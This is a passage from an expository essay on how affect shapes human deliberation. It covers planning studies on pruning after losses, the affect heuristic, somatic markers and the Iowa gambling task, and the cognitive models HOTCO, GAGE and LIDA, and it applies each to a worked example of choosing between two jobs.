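*Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) again reports pruning, alongside other shortcuts. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel, 2015) explains that participants also broke long problems into shorter ones and reused earlier solutions. They worked out these strategies without instructions and still pruned within the shorter problems, even when pruning cost them money.

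*The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning* (2017) used brain imaging with a version of the task. When pruning influenced planning, activity increased in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain linked to depression. This activity was distinct from that associated with planning and valuation in general. Roiser, one of the researchers behind these experiments, reports that every participant in the imaging study planned worse when the best sequence included a large loss. Avoiding such sequences also involved the amygdala. The activity in these regions makes an affective explanation more likely, but it doesn't show that participants felt anything when they stopped.

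The relation to mood is much less certain. In the 2012 experiment, healthy participants with more depressive symptoms were more likely to stop searching after large losses (corrected p = 0.03), but not after other moves. Their symptoms were very mild, with an average score of 3.7 on a standard questionnaire, and pruning was not related to neuroticism, a known risk factor for depression. The 2017 study instead linked pruning to mild anxiety.

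Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, tested 30 people with depression who were not taking antidepressants and 31 healthy people. An earlier theory held that reduced serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, weakens pruning in depression, so that depressed people spend more time on sequences that turn out badly. Both groups pruned strongly, and the depressed group did not prune less than the healthy group. The data were about 3.7 times as likely if the groups pruned equally after losses as if they differed. Among the depressed participants, pruning was also unrelated to symptom severity.

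This is fairly good evidence against a large difference in pruning in mild or moderate depression. However, the large loss was always 140, so pruning did not worsen participants' results, and depressed people might still prune differently when it does. Faulkner and colleagues found that the large gain attracted participants about three times as strongly as the large loss repelled them, the reverse of the pattern in 2012. Pruning therefore appears even in people who are not especially sensitive to losses, although they warn that the task makes it hard to separate pruning from a taste for risk.

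### When approach and avoidance get in the way

Attraction to a large gain can also distort a plan. In the 2012 task, moving to one box cost 20 pence but gave access to the gain of 140. Participants rightly went there more than 90 per cent of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they couldn't collect the gain, and the other key would have earned them 20 pence, but they still went to the costly box about 40 per cent of the time.

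Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, in *Action versus valence in decision making*, review experiments designed to isolate such effects. Most tasks reward people for doing something, so they can't separate the effect of an expected reward from the effect of preparing to act. These experiments cross the two, using a different picture to signal each condition:

| | To win money | To avoid losing money |
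|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Easier to learn | Harder to learn |
| Hold back | Harder to learn | Easier to learn |

Expected rewards promote action and expected punishments suppress it, so people don't learn all four conditions equally well, as they should if they learned only from consequences. Some participants did much worse than chance when they had to hold back to win. Clear instructions and practice raised accuracy above 95 per cent in every condition, but people still pressed the button more slowly to avoid a loss.

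The model that Guitart-Masip and colleagues describe adds a Pavlovian term to what people have learned:

tendency to act = learned value of acting + general bias towards acting + p × value of the situation

Suppose someone has learned that holding back is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 0.1, and has a general bias of 0.25 towards acting. Without the last term, acting scores 0.35, so they will usually hold back. With it, if the situation is worth 0.4 and p is 0.5, acting scores 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, so they will usually press the button and miss the reward. *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning* reports that people with a stronger Pavlovian influence performed worse when seeking rewards.

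Guitart-Masip and colleagues think the bias may survive because approaching good things and withdrawing from bad ones usually worked for our ancestors. An animal that freezes at a mortal threat doesn't have to learn the response by trial and error. Huys and colleagues explain pruning in a similar way, as Pavlovian inhibition applied to thought instead of movement. A useful study would test whether the people who prune most also find it hardest to act under threat of punishment. If the explanation is right, the loss of 70 could stop someone from thinking job B through, and could also make them slow to apply if they chose it anyway.

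### Options that never come to mind

Pruning stops the planner partway through considering a sequence. Affect might also keep an option from coming to mind. Someone who feels hopeless may never think of job B, or of taking job A and training in the evenings.

In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, Onysk and Huys (2025) propose that affect helps people decide what to think about. De Sousa similarly holds that emotions filter the facts and options people reason about. Onysk and Huys add that a single underlying state limits what people consider, and that this is why their moods, thoughts and the stories they tell about themselves influence one another.

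In Onysk and Huys's first study, 704 people wrote answers to eight open questions about symptoms of depression, then completed standard questionnaires. Large language models estimated the questionnaire answers from the texts. Estimated and actual total scores correlated at 0.87 for the depression questionnaire on which the open questions were based, 0.84 for another depression questionnaire and 0.75 for anxiety. The researchers also found patterns inside a language model that corresponded to particular symptoms. Changing these patterns shifted most of the model's questionnaire answers in the expected direction.

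Descriptions of symptoms unsurprisingly predict ratings of the same symptoms, and changing a language model doesn't show what happens in a person. The second study, with 553 people, was a more direct test. Participants listened to a positive or negative account based on the least or most hopeless answers from the first study. They retold it and then wrote a continuation in the same style. The researchers measured participants' mood, depressive symptoms and memory for emotional words before and after. The accounts affected what participants wrote, their mood and their memory. The size of the effects depended on how strongly the underlying state the researchers had identified was engaged.

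This is good evidence that a story can change mood and thought together, but weaker evidence that affect limits the options people consider, because remembering emotional words is quite different from listing possible plans. Researchers could test the second claim more directly by changing people's moods, asking them to list every option they can think of, and then seeing whether they choose differently when given the options they missed.

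### When stopping early is sensible

Pruning makes sense when thinking takes a lot of time or effort and the abandoned branch is unlikely to change the decision. In one of Huys's three-move problems, stopping at the large loss nearly halved the work and still left one of the two best routes. Pruning becomes an error when large gains regularly follow large losses, as they may with training, surgery or investment.

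*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a planner that searches where further thought is most likely to be useful. On reaching job B's loss of 70, such a planner would check whether the rest of the branch could be worth more than 90, the amount needed to beat job A. Since B might bring 140 and finding out takes only one more step, the planner should continue.

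This planner also uses values learned from experience for the parts it doesn't search. That could correct much of the error, which comes from treating the unexplored future as worth nothing. If the person who continues 60 per cent of the time assumed a value of 60 whenever they stopped, job B would be worth −70 + 0.6 × 112 + 0.4 × 60 = 21.2, slightly more than job A. Huys and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2012, but it didn't explain their participants' choices any better.

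An agent can prune its search without affect, or even a loss. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* examines whether people drop improbable outcomes, good or bad, to make planning easier. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes an artificial agent that stops evaluating a plan once it looks much worse than the best one so far. Such an agent could continue past a large loss if every alternative looked about as bad. Its rule is not enough to make very deep trees manageable. Any agent with limited time needs some way to stop searching, but only the human evidence suggests that a reaction to loss stops the search.

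## Judging options: feelings used as evidence

Someone who works out all the consequences of both jobs, with the right amounts and probabilities, can still turn down the better one if they count a feeling as a reason. They might feel uneasy while considering job B, take the unease as a sign that something is wrong with B, and weigh that sign alongside the pay and the risk.

Suppose the unease really comes from a news report about a bankruptcy in an unrelated industry. If the person counts it as −25 against B, they get:

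value of B = −70 + 0.8 × 140 − 25 = 17

Job A is worth 20, so they take it. Their estimate of B's chances hasn't changed. It would have fallen if failed ventures had come to mind more easily.

The unease reverses the choice only because it counts against B alone. If it also took 25 off job A, A would be worth −5 and B would still be worth more. The feeling must therefore affect one option more than the other. Pham's *Emotion and Rationality* reviews experiments that suggest two reasons why it might. Feelings distort judgements more when what people are judging is ambiguous, and people are more likely to mistake the source of a feeling when that source resembles the decision. For example, a bankruptcy resembles a risky venture more than it does a guaranteed gain.

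### Noticing the cause

Pham describes a classic study by Schwarz and Clore in which people surveyed on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives than people surveyed on rainy days. Both groups apparently took a mood caused by the weather as evidence about their lives. Such effects usually disappear when people recognize the real cause of their feelings. Pham thinks this is why people are less likely to misread intense emotions, which tend to have obvious causes.

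The person comparing the jobs could therefore correct the mistake by remembering the news report, which would bring B back to 42. This probably works less well for biased memory, because someone who knows why they are gloomy still won't have recalled the missing success stories. The thirsty volunteers who drank more after being shown happy faces couldn't make this correction either, because they never noticed the faces.

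The weather study has not held up well. Lucas and Lawless (2013) examined answers from more than a million Americans and found almost no relation between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Weather may not change most people's moods, so this result is stronger evidence against the weather example than against the general idea that people use their feelings as evidence. Other experiments in Pham's review changed feelings more directly. For instance, people who had just watched a pleasant film rated a soft drink more favourably than people who had watched an unpleasant film.

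Knowing the cause of a feeling helps less when the feeling is relevant to the decision. *Follow the heart or the head?* (Luo and Yu, 2015) describes a traveller who has worked out which of two holiday destinations is better, then remembers a recent plane crash there and chooses the other. The traveller knows that the crash caused the anxiety and that crashes are extremely rare. But a crash has some bearing on the trip, so the traveller still has to decide how much weight the anxiety deserves.

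### The affect heuristic

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues propose that people often judge the risks and benefits of something by their single overall feeling about it. They call this the affect heuristic. If people like something, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low.

Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested this in 2000. In one experiment, people who read only that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks. Information about risk likewise changed judgements of benefit. In another experiment, people rated the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies. High benefit ratings went with low risk ratings, and this link was stronger when people had to answer quickly. This fits Luo and Yu's view that people rely more on emotion when they lack time or information.

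For job B, the heuristic could make people count the same advantage twice. If the prospect of gaining 140 makes someone feel good about B, and that feeling raises their estimate of its chances from 0.8 to 0.9, they will value the job at 56 instead of 42, even though the size of the gain doesn't affect its probability.

The experiments don't show conclusively that a feeling connects the two judgements. The experimenters changed what people read, and someone who concluded from the text that nuclear power was good might lower their estimate of its risks without feeling anything. The time-pressure result makes it more likely that people relied on a quick overall evaluation, but that evaluation could be a belief rather than a feeling.

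### Damasio's somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis proposes a mechanism by which experience could produce feelings about options. It grew out of work with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These patients kept their intelligence and memory but made decisions that harmed their long-term interests. One of them, Elliot, agonised over the simplest long-term decisions.

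*Unconscious knowledge* sets out the hypothesis, which works roughly as follows:

1. An outcome changes the state of the body. Losing money, for example, may make the heart race.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores an association between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state.
3. When the person later considers a similar situation, the association reactivates the emotional response. This is the somatic marker.
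4. The marker makes the option seem good or bad and so influences the choice.

The response can travel through the body itself, which Damasio calls the body loop. More often, the brain imitates the bodily change without producing it, which he calls the "as-if" loop. The as-if loop makes the hypothesis more plausible, since people don't break into a sweat over every choice, but also harder to test, because a defender can use it to explain any choice made without a measurable bodily reaction.

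### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game to test the hypothesis. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The first ten cards of each deck work out like this:

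| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision* explains that they looked at the five seconds before each choice. Healthy players reacted more strongly before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients didn't develop these anticipatory reactions. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the reactions steered healthy players away from the bad decks before they consciously knew which ones were bad.

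The decks make the choices hard to interpret. Deck B loses money over time but wins nine times out of ten, and *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* questions whether it should count as a bad deck. Deck C's losses of $50 only cancel the $50 gain on the same card, so players never finish a turn worse off. Someone who dislikes frequent losses would avoid A and be content with the other three, including B. Their choices would then reflect how often they lost, without any marker summing up what each deck was worth.

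### How much the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the task with more detailed questions about the decks. Players who chose well could usually explain why, and could do so much earlier than Bechara and colleagues had thought. The original questions had probably been too vague to reveal this knowledge. If players already know that C and D pay better, their choices can be explained without an unconscious marker.

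Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that markers don't have to be unconscious. They also argued that knowledge isn't enough, because some patients could say which decks were bad and still chose them. This is a good defence of the idea that the patients lack something other than knowledge, but it need not be a bodily signal. In their answer, Maia and McClelland suggested another explanation, that the patients have trouble unlearning a first impression. The first eight cards of deck B all win $100, so B looks excellent until the ninth card. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the decks so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage chose about as well as healthy people. The philosopher Philip Gerrans offers a third explanation, that the patients can't properly imagine future events.

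Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, tested more directly whether knowledge or bodily reactions came first. They recorded skin conductance and asked players about the decks every ten cards. Most players had some knowledge of the decks from about the twentieth card, and they learned to choose the good decks after gaining that knowledge. Anticipatory skin conductance did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a task in which the chances of winning changed over time, and also found no support for somatic markers in skin conductance.

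A larger body of evidence is slightly more favourable. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found that people with stronger anticipatory reactions did somewhat better at the task (r = 0.22). This accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in performance. It also doesn't show that the reactions helped, since players may sweat because they already know that a deck is dangerous.

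*Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that players' behaviour doesn't entirely reflect what they know, so their knowledge and behaviour may come from partly separate processes. The task gives good evidence that ventromedial damage impairs some kinds of learning or choice, but weak evidence that healthy people rely on signals from the body. It gives even weaker evidence that deliberation in general depends on such signals, because players learn from repeated wins and losses, whereas someone choosing between two unfamiliar jobs may have no comparable history to draw on.

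### Three standards of rationality

Pham argues that emotion cannot be called rational or irrational in general, because "rational" can refer to three standards. Logical rationality requires sound inferences and consistent preferences. Material rationality requires choices that serve the person's own aims. Ecological rationality requires behaviour that serves moral, social or evolutionary purposes, even against the person's own interests. A bystander who tackles an armed mugger, for example, may be acting rationally in the ecological sense but not in the material sense.

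Incidental affect is most harmful when reasoning is judged by the logical standard. Intense anxiety distorts beliefs and reduces working memory, and anxious people sometimes choose before they have looked at every option. But mild sadness often improves reasoning. Sad people examine arguments more carefully, rely less on stereotypes and are more consistent in their preferences. One explanation is that they take their sadness as a sign that something is wrong and needs attention. Anger has the opposite effect, apparently because it makes people feel certain. Good moods make people more creative but less thorough. A sad person might therefore compare the two jobs more carefully than a cheerful person would, provided they didn't also count their sadness against job B.

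Integral affect can be a quick and consistent guide to what people value, which is an advantage by both the logical and material standards. Its typical faults are that it favours immediate outcomes and is insensitive to quantity. Hsee and Rottenstreich found that people would give more to save four pandas than one when dots represented the animals, but about the same amount when they saw pictures. Emotions do better by the ecological standard, since they seem to promote social and moral behaviour.

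Pham concluded that intensely negative emotional states damage self-control but don't necessarily make people take more risks. A meta-analysis by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 68 samples with 9,544 participants and found that fear and anxiety generally went with fewer risky choices and higher estimates of risk (r = 0.22), though results varied widely between studies. The analysis also included people with anxiety disorders and studies that measured fear without inducing it, so the average doesn't show how much a passing, unrelated fear would change someone's choice.

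### HOTCO

In the calculation with −25, the feeling is one more number to add. The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks feelings and beliefs influence each other in a more complicated way. His program HOTCO, short for "hot coherence", represents a decision as a network with a unit for each belief, goal or possible action. Each unit has a valence and an activation, which represents how far the person accepts what the unit stands for. Positive links connect units that fit together, such as an action and the goal it serves, and negative links connect units that conflict.

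In an example from Thagard's *How to Make Decisions* (2001), pain has a negative valence of its own, and the idea of a dentist acquires one to the extent that a person believes dentists cause pain. A person's gut feeling about an option results from many such influences, but the person is aware only of the feeling.

To find that result, the program starts every unit near zero, except for one that supplies activation to the others, and updates them all repeatedly until they stop changing. Wolf and Schröder, in *The critical role of emotional communication for motivated reasoning*, give the rule for activation in a model they based on HOTCO:

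- Net input = the sum of link weight × activation over all connected units
- If net input is above 0: new activation = old activation × (1 − d) + net input × (1 − old activation)
- Otherwise: new activation = old activation × (1 − d) + net input × (old activation + 1)

Here *d* is the decay rate, set at 0.05, and activation stays between −1 (complete rejection) and +1 (complete acceptance). In Thagard's program, valence spreads by the same kind of rule, but each connected unit contributes its link weight × activation × valence. Thagard compares this to expected utility, with activation corresponding to probability and valence to utility. If activations and valences exactly matched probabilities and utilities, and every link had a weight of 1, job B would receive 0.8 × 140 − 1 × 70 = 42. But he doesn't require activations to obey the laws of probability.

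In this version, beliefs affect feelings. A later version, HOTCO 2, also adds the valence input to the net input for activation, so feelings can change beliefs. Suppose someone is deciding whether job B's employer is reliable, and the evidence provides a constant input of +0.05. The belief that the employer is reliable settles at an activation of 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5, so they accept it. If their dislike of the manager contributes another −0.06, the total input is −0.01 and the activation settles at about −0.17, so they reject the belief even though the evidence is the same.

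### Juries and electric cars

Thagard used the later version to explain the acquittal of the former football star O.J. Simpson in his murder trial. *Why wasn't O.J. convicted?* (2003) compares four explanations of the jury's reasoning, including one based on probability and one based on wishful thinking, and concludes that emotional coherence is the most plausible. In a review of Thagard's book *Hot Thought*, the philosopher Stefan Linquist objects that the model seems to reach the jury's verdict only because Thagard increased the influence of valence. This objection is serious because a single verdict can't test a model with a setting that can be adjusted to produce either outcome.

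Wolf and Schröder's simulation has a firmer basis in data. They surveyed 480 drivers about electric and conventional cars and built a separate network for each person. Each network had units for the two kinds of car and for five goals, including comfort and protecting the environment. The strength of the links depended on the person's ratings of, for example, how important comfort was to them, how well each car provided it and how they felt about it. When the networks settled, the activation of each car's unit correlated strongly with the person's separately measured attitude to that car (r = 0.93).

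This match shows that the networks can combine such ratings sensibly, but it is less impressive than it looks because the questionnaire that measured attitudes also asked how well the cars served people's goals. It therefore partly measured what the researchers had put into the networks. A simple weighted sum of the same ratings might match the attitudes just as well.

The survey also showed that attitudes affect how people judge evidence. Participants read short statements for and against the cars. They agreed more with statements that fitted their existing attitudes, and considered the people who wrote them more likeable and competent. In the simulation, a factual argument could change only the links that represented beliefs, an emotional argument only those that represented feelings, and a combined argument both. But the researchers fitted five settings of the learning rule to the attitude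 changes participants reported, so these results depend more on adjusting the model to the data than the original match does.

A decision may also influence the feelings that bear on it. As people approach a conclusion, they come to see the considerations that support it as stronger and the others as weaker. Simon, Stenstrom and Read designed experiments to extend this finding to feelings and motivation. If the finding does extend to feelings, someone's unease about job B could partly result from already leaning towards job A, and counting that unease as a further reason against B would be circular.

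### Whether people can trust the result

Thagard doubts that people can make decisions without emotional coherence, so he recommends improving what goes into it. He suggests that people list their goals and options, think about which goals matter, check their beliefs against the evidence, and only then consult their gut feeling. He thinks a feeling at that point can correct a calculation. For example, someone whose calculation favors philosophy over computer science, but who then feels strongly that they don't want to study philosophy, may have given their goals the wrong weights.

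Linquist points out that people often don't know what they are feeling or why, so they may not be able to tell useful feelings from misleading ones. A procedure that trusts the wrong feelings could be worse than one that ignores feelings. In the experiments on noticing a feeling's cause, people do discount a feeling once they know it is irrelevant, which partly supports Thagard. But they usually learned this from an experimenter, while someone with a vague unease about job B has to work out alone whether it is relevant.

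Linquist also argues that HOTCO can't represent recalcitrant emotions such as phobias. If a person believes that a snake is harmless, is occupied with something else and has never bitten anyone, the effect of these beliefs should spread through the network and calm the person. But someone with a phobia stays afraid. A modeller could reproduce the phobia by making the link between the snake and fear outweigh everything else, but this would describe the phobia without explaining it.

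### GAGE

Thagard and Brandon Wagar built a second model from simulated neurons that fire in pulses. They named it GAGE, after Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his head. The model's groups of neurons represent brain areas instead of beliefs and goals. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicts the consequences of an option, the amygdala produces an immediate emotional reaction, and the hippocampus provides the context. The nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in reward, combines these signals and lets through responses that fit the context.

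When Wagar and Thagard disabled connections in the model, its decisions changed roughly as patients' decisions do after similar damage. Linquist finds this more impressive than HOTCO's results, because known anatomy constrains the model. He rejects Thagard's claim that the two programs describe the same process at different levels of detail. HOTCO links ideas by meaning, and there is little reason to expect ideas with related meanings to occupy neighbouring groups of neurons.

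GAGE shows that a network could integrate predicted consequences with emotional reactions and, when damaged, make choices like those of patients. It doesn't show that patients make these choices for the same reason, since difficulty unlearning first impressions could produce similar ones. Because GAGE simulates only the brain, it also can't show whether signals from the body matter. *The semantic pointer theory of emotion* (Kajić, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) describes a later model, POEM, that includes the body by combining physiology with appraisal and language.

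## A complete deliberation in the LIDA architecture

LIDA, an architecture that Stan Franklin and his colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, divides a decision into many short steps. This makes it easier to see where affect could change the outcome than in Thagard's HOTCO, where a decision emerges as the whole network settles.

LIDA grew out of IDA, a program that found new jobs for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. IDA negotiated with sailors by email and had to consider the Navy's needs and policies as well as each sailor's preferences. LIDA adds learning and is meant to model minds in general.

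### One cycle

LIDA is based on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Groups of them compete for attention, and the winning group's content becomes available to all the others. Baars compares consciousness to a bright spot on the stage of a dark theatre. In LIDA, "conscious" means only that the program has broadcast some content to its other parts. In *LIDA*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) do not claim that the program experiences anything.

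A single cycle runs roughly like this:

1. Input from the senses activates nodes in perceptual memory, which stand for things such as objects, events and feelings.
2. The active nodes enter a workspace and bring back related memories. Small programs called codelets link these pieces into a model of the current situation.
3. Other codelets each look for one kind of content in that model, such as something sudden or something that would help with a goal, and enter it in a competition. The entry with the highest activation wins.
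4. LIDA broadcasts the winning content to the rest of the system.
5. Procedural memory holds templates for actions, each with a context and an expected result. Templates that match the broadcast become candidates, and LIDA selects one. The action may be internal, such as adding a step to an imagined plan.
6. The broadcast also updates LIDA's memories. New entries fade unless later broadcasts reinforce them.

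*A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues) estimates that a cycle takes 200 to 500 milliseconds in humans. This is longer than the Common Model's 50 milliseconds, partly because each LIDA cycle includes recall and building the model of the situation. But the cycles overlap, so five to ten can occur every second, and a minute of thought would contain 300 to 600.

Most actions take only a cycle or two. A driver who turns left on a familiar route is conscious of the street but usually doesn't consciously choose to turn. In an emergency, LIDA can skip the broadcast, as when a driver brakes before becoming aware that another car has swerved in front. Franklin's group took these "alarms" from Sloman, who developed H-CogAff, and they work much like Simon's interrupt system.

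### Feelings as motivators

Each feeling in LIDA is a node that is either always positive or always negative, and its activation represents the feeling's current intensity. A diver's distress at running out of air and relief at the next breath are therefore separate nodes. Several feelings can be active at once, such as fear and exhilaration on a roller coaster. An emotion is a feeling with content, such as fear of an approaching truck. LIDA's designers also use "feeling" for nodes that never win the competition for consciousness, so "affect" would be a more accurate term.

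Affect can enter at almost every step of the cycle. It helps to retrieve memories, and it adds activation to the content it is attached to, which helps that content win the competition. A broadcast feeling strengthens actions whose context includes it. Affect can also alter how the agent carries out an action, as when an angry person squeezes a drink can too hard. Stronger affect speeds up learning, but very strong affect interferes with it. An action counts as successful if the feelings associated with its result are positive overall, and the agent is then more likely to choose it in future.

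CLARION calculates drives in a separate subsystem, whereas LIDA has no built-in drives and uses feelings to motivate the agent. Franklin and colleagues argue that this makes an agent flexible. Hunger can motivate it to eat anything it has learned to find satisfying, so nobody has to specify what to eat in every circumstance, and a fear of one thing can extend to similar things. This is a good argument for building affect into an agent that can learn and lives in a complicated environment. It doesn't show that every agent needs affect, and Franklin and colleagues mention bacteria that follow nutrients by a purely physical mechanism and programs whose drives are if-then rules.

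Wallach, Franklin and Allen's *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* quotes a stronger claim by Douglas Watt, that it is logically impossible to separate the representation of value from whatever directs attention or organises behaviour. Even if Watt is right, an agent would need only some representation of value, such as a utility function.

LIDA's design also seems to allow choices without affect, because feelings may be its only dedicated motivators but are not its only source of activation. When a codelet enters content in the competition, the activation it assigns depends on how active the content already is, how successful the codelet has been before, how well the content matches what the codelet looks for, and whether attention has recovered from the last very strong broadcast. Neutral content could win on these grounds, and LIDA could then select an action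 because it suits the situation and has worked before.

### Proposals, objections and a timer

LIDA deliberates when no learned response seems to fit, usually because the situation is new. Its model of deliberation comes from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described decisions as an exchange between ideas that propose, object and support. In an example from Franklin's group, a thirsty person thinks of orange juice but objects that it is too sweet, then thinks of beer but objects that it is too early in the day. Then they remember that juice is more nutritious, and since no further objection comes to mind, they drink the juice.

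In LIDA, codelets bring up proposals, objections and supporting thoughts, each of which has to win the competition for attention. A proposal that wins starts a timer. An objection stops and resets it, and a supporting thought or another proposal starts it again. If the timer runs out, the agent adopts the current proposal as its goal, and actions that would achieve it get high activation.

To prevent an endless exchange, codelets lose some activation each time their idea wins, and the timer gets shorter with every restart. A reminder of an approaching deadline can shorten it further. The design also includes a metacognitive process that could break off the exchange and choose an option. An agent may therefore decide while it still has objections.

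This way of stopping doesn't require the agent to compare its options. LIDA can accept the first proposal that meets no objection, even if there is a better one it hasn't thought of. The agent can make comparisons if it has learned how. For example, Wallach and colleagues describe an architect who wants to save as many trees as possible, and so imagines several floor plans and evaluates each before cutting anything down. But such a comparison is a series of internal actions, which the agent has to select and complete before the timer runs out.

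### The two jobs in LIDA

Suppose a letter offers someone job B while job A is still open. Affect could change the result at each stage of the decision:

| Stage | What happens | Possible effect of affect |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | The letter brings to mind a cost of 70 and a possible gain of 140 | Fear or excitement brings back memories of failures or successes |
| First proposal | The person thinks of taking A or of taking B | Fear of debt favours A, and excitement favours B |
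| Imagining B | The person works through the cost, then the gain | Fear prompts an objection at the cost, before the person reaches the gain |
| Exchange | Objections and supporting thoughts compete | A strong feeling keeps one side in the exchange for longer |
| Decision | The timer runs out | Worry about a deadline leaves less time for objections |
| Learning | The person finds out how the job went | A painful result makes a similar choice less likely |

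The second stage matters because if taking A comes to mind first and nothing seems wrong with it, the timer can run out before the person has considered B. At the third stage, an early objection could have the same effect as pruning by turning the person's attention to another proposal, although LIDA has no special rule for pruning.

Even if the person avoids both problems and correctly works out that B is worth 42 and A is worth 20, affect could still decide the exchange. The designers give no numbers for this, but in a simple example, an idea needs an activation above 0.4 to win attention and loses 0.2 each time it wins. The case for B starts at 0.9 and takes turns with the objection that B costs 70.

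| | Starting activation of the objection | Times the case for B wins | Times the objection wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.7 | 3 | 2 | The timer runs out with no further objection, so the person takes B |
| Anxious | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | B drops out, and the person takes A if nothing counts against it |

Fear has let the objection win one more time without changing the person's estimates of either job, and by then the case for B is too weak to return. The outcome depends on which side becomes too weak first, and that side doesn't necessarily have the worse argument. But persistent objections can also be useful because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, they may force the agent to find a better proposal, such as asking B's employer to pay for the training.

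Excitement could help B in the same way, because a feeling's intensity adds activation whether the feeling is positive or negative. Affect in LIDA therefore has no general bias towards caution.

The last stage can also go wrong, because Job B fails one time in five. The person could choose well, be unlucky and learn to avoid similar jobs.

### Rules and values in moral decisions

Wallach and colleagues think most moral decisions rely on the same mechanisms. In their example, someone who uses Photoshop at work thinks of copying it onto their home computer. Because they associate copying software with stealing, the idea brings to mind the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objection based on the rule wins attention and stops the timer. The person then thinks they would use the program mostly for work, which starts the timer again.

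LIDA stores rules much as it stores facts, but values exist only as learned links between feelings and things such as people, objects or actions. These links grow stronger when the agent attends to them. The values an agent learns may be bad. For example, negative feelings may attach to people outside the agent's own group and lead to prejudice. Wallach and colleagues describe LIDA itself as morally neutral.

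If the person applies the rule often enough, LIDA can form a new node for "don't copy software without a licence", with links to negative feelings. The node then prevents the proposal from arising. Deliberation can thus create affective reactions that make later deliberation unnecessary. Copying can also become automatic if the licence allows a second installation, but only after a deliberation has permitted it at least once.

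Wallach, Allen and Franklin explain in *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011) that a strong prohibition, such as the one against killing, is hard to override because it is linked to feelings such as shame and fear. But a rule could also win attention because it has often been useful or fits the situation exactly. LIDA therefore seems to allow for the person Smithies describes, who does their duty without any feeling about it.

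One objection is that such an exchange is only a competition between urges. Wallach and colleagues accept that the mechanism could work that way, but think it counts as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. "The training would use up my savings" is a reason, unlike a surge of dread. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because in the example with numbers both sides consist of reasons and fear still determines which side wins.

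Wallach and colleagues also ask whether a feeling that a program represents only as a symbol or formula could have its full effect on a choice. Damasio's somatic markers, for instance, can work through the body. In LIDA's competition, a number with the same activation and links as a bodily feeling would have the same effect, but it is less clear whether a programmer could reproduce all those links.

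### What has been built

Much of this account of deliberation existed only as a design in 2016, when the tutorial by Franklin and colleagues listed the state of each part:

| Status | Parts of LIDA |
|---|---|
| Built | Workspace, competition and broadcast, memory for facts and events, procedural memory, action selection |
| Partly built | Perception, attention codelets, learning, control of movement |
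| Not built | Emotions and appraisal, alarms, deliberation with a timer |

A separate LIDA agent partly implemented moral decision-making, but the general software lacked it. LIDA's predecessor, IDA, did have working versions of the different types of decision, including deliberation. *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) later presented a motivational system for LIDA, based on feelings, that ranges from alarms and appraisal to deliberation and planning.

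The simulations that Franklin's group has compared with human data mostly concern timing and attention. In one, an agent had to press a button when a light turned green. Its cycles averaged 283 milliseconds, compared with about 200 estimated from people's reaction times. Franklin and colleagues think people are faster because they prepare to press before the light changes, which the agent couldn't do.

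Another simulation reproduced the "attentional blink", in which people watching for two letters in a rapid stream of digits often miss the second letter if it comes shortly after the first with a digit in between. The agent made the same mistake when its attention took about 400 milliseconds to recover after the first letter. These results give some support to LIDA's account of attention, but neither task tests whether feelings influence deliberation.

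### Testing whether the feelings do any work

On a rival account, feelings merely accompany the decision. The person sees that B threatens their savings, and this thought produces both the objection and the unease. Both accounts predict that people will feel uneasy when they object, so we can't tell which is right by measuring unease during a decision.

An experiment that changed the feeling separately would be more informative. Researchers could teach people the amounts and probabilities for both jobs, check that they had understood them, and then frighten half of them with something unrelated. Everyone would think aloud while choosing. If LIDA is right, the frightened people should object to B's cost sooner or more often, and this should explain any difference in their choices. If feelings only accompany decisions, the frightened people should feel worse but reason and choose like the others.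 If fear changes their choices without changing which considerations come up, that would suggest they treat the fear itself as evidence against B.

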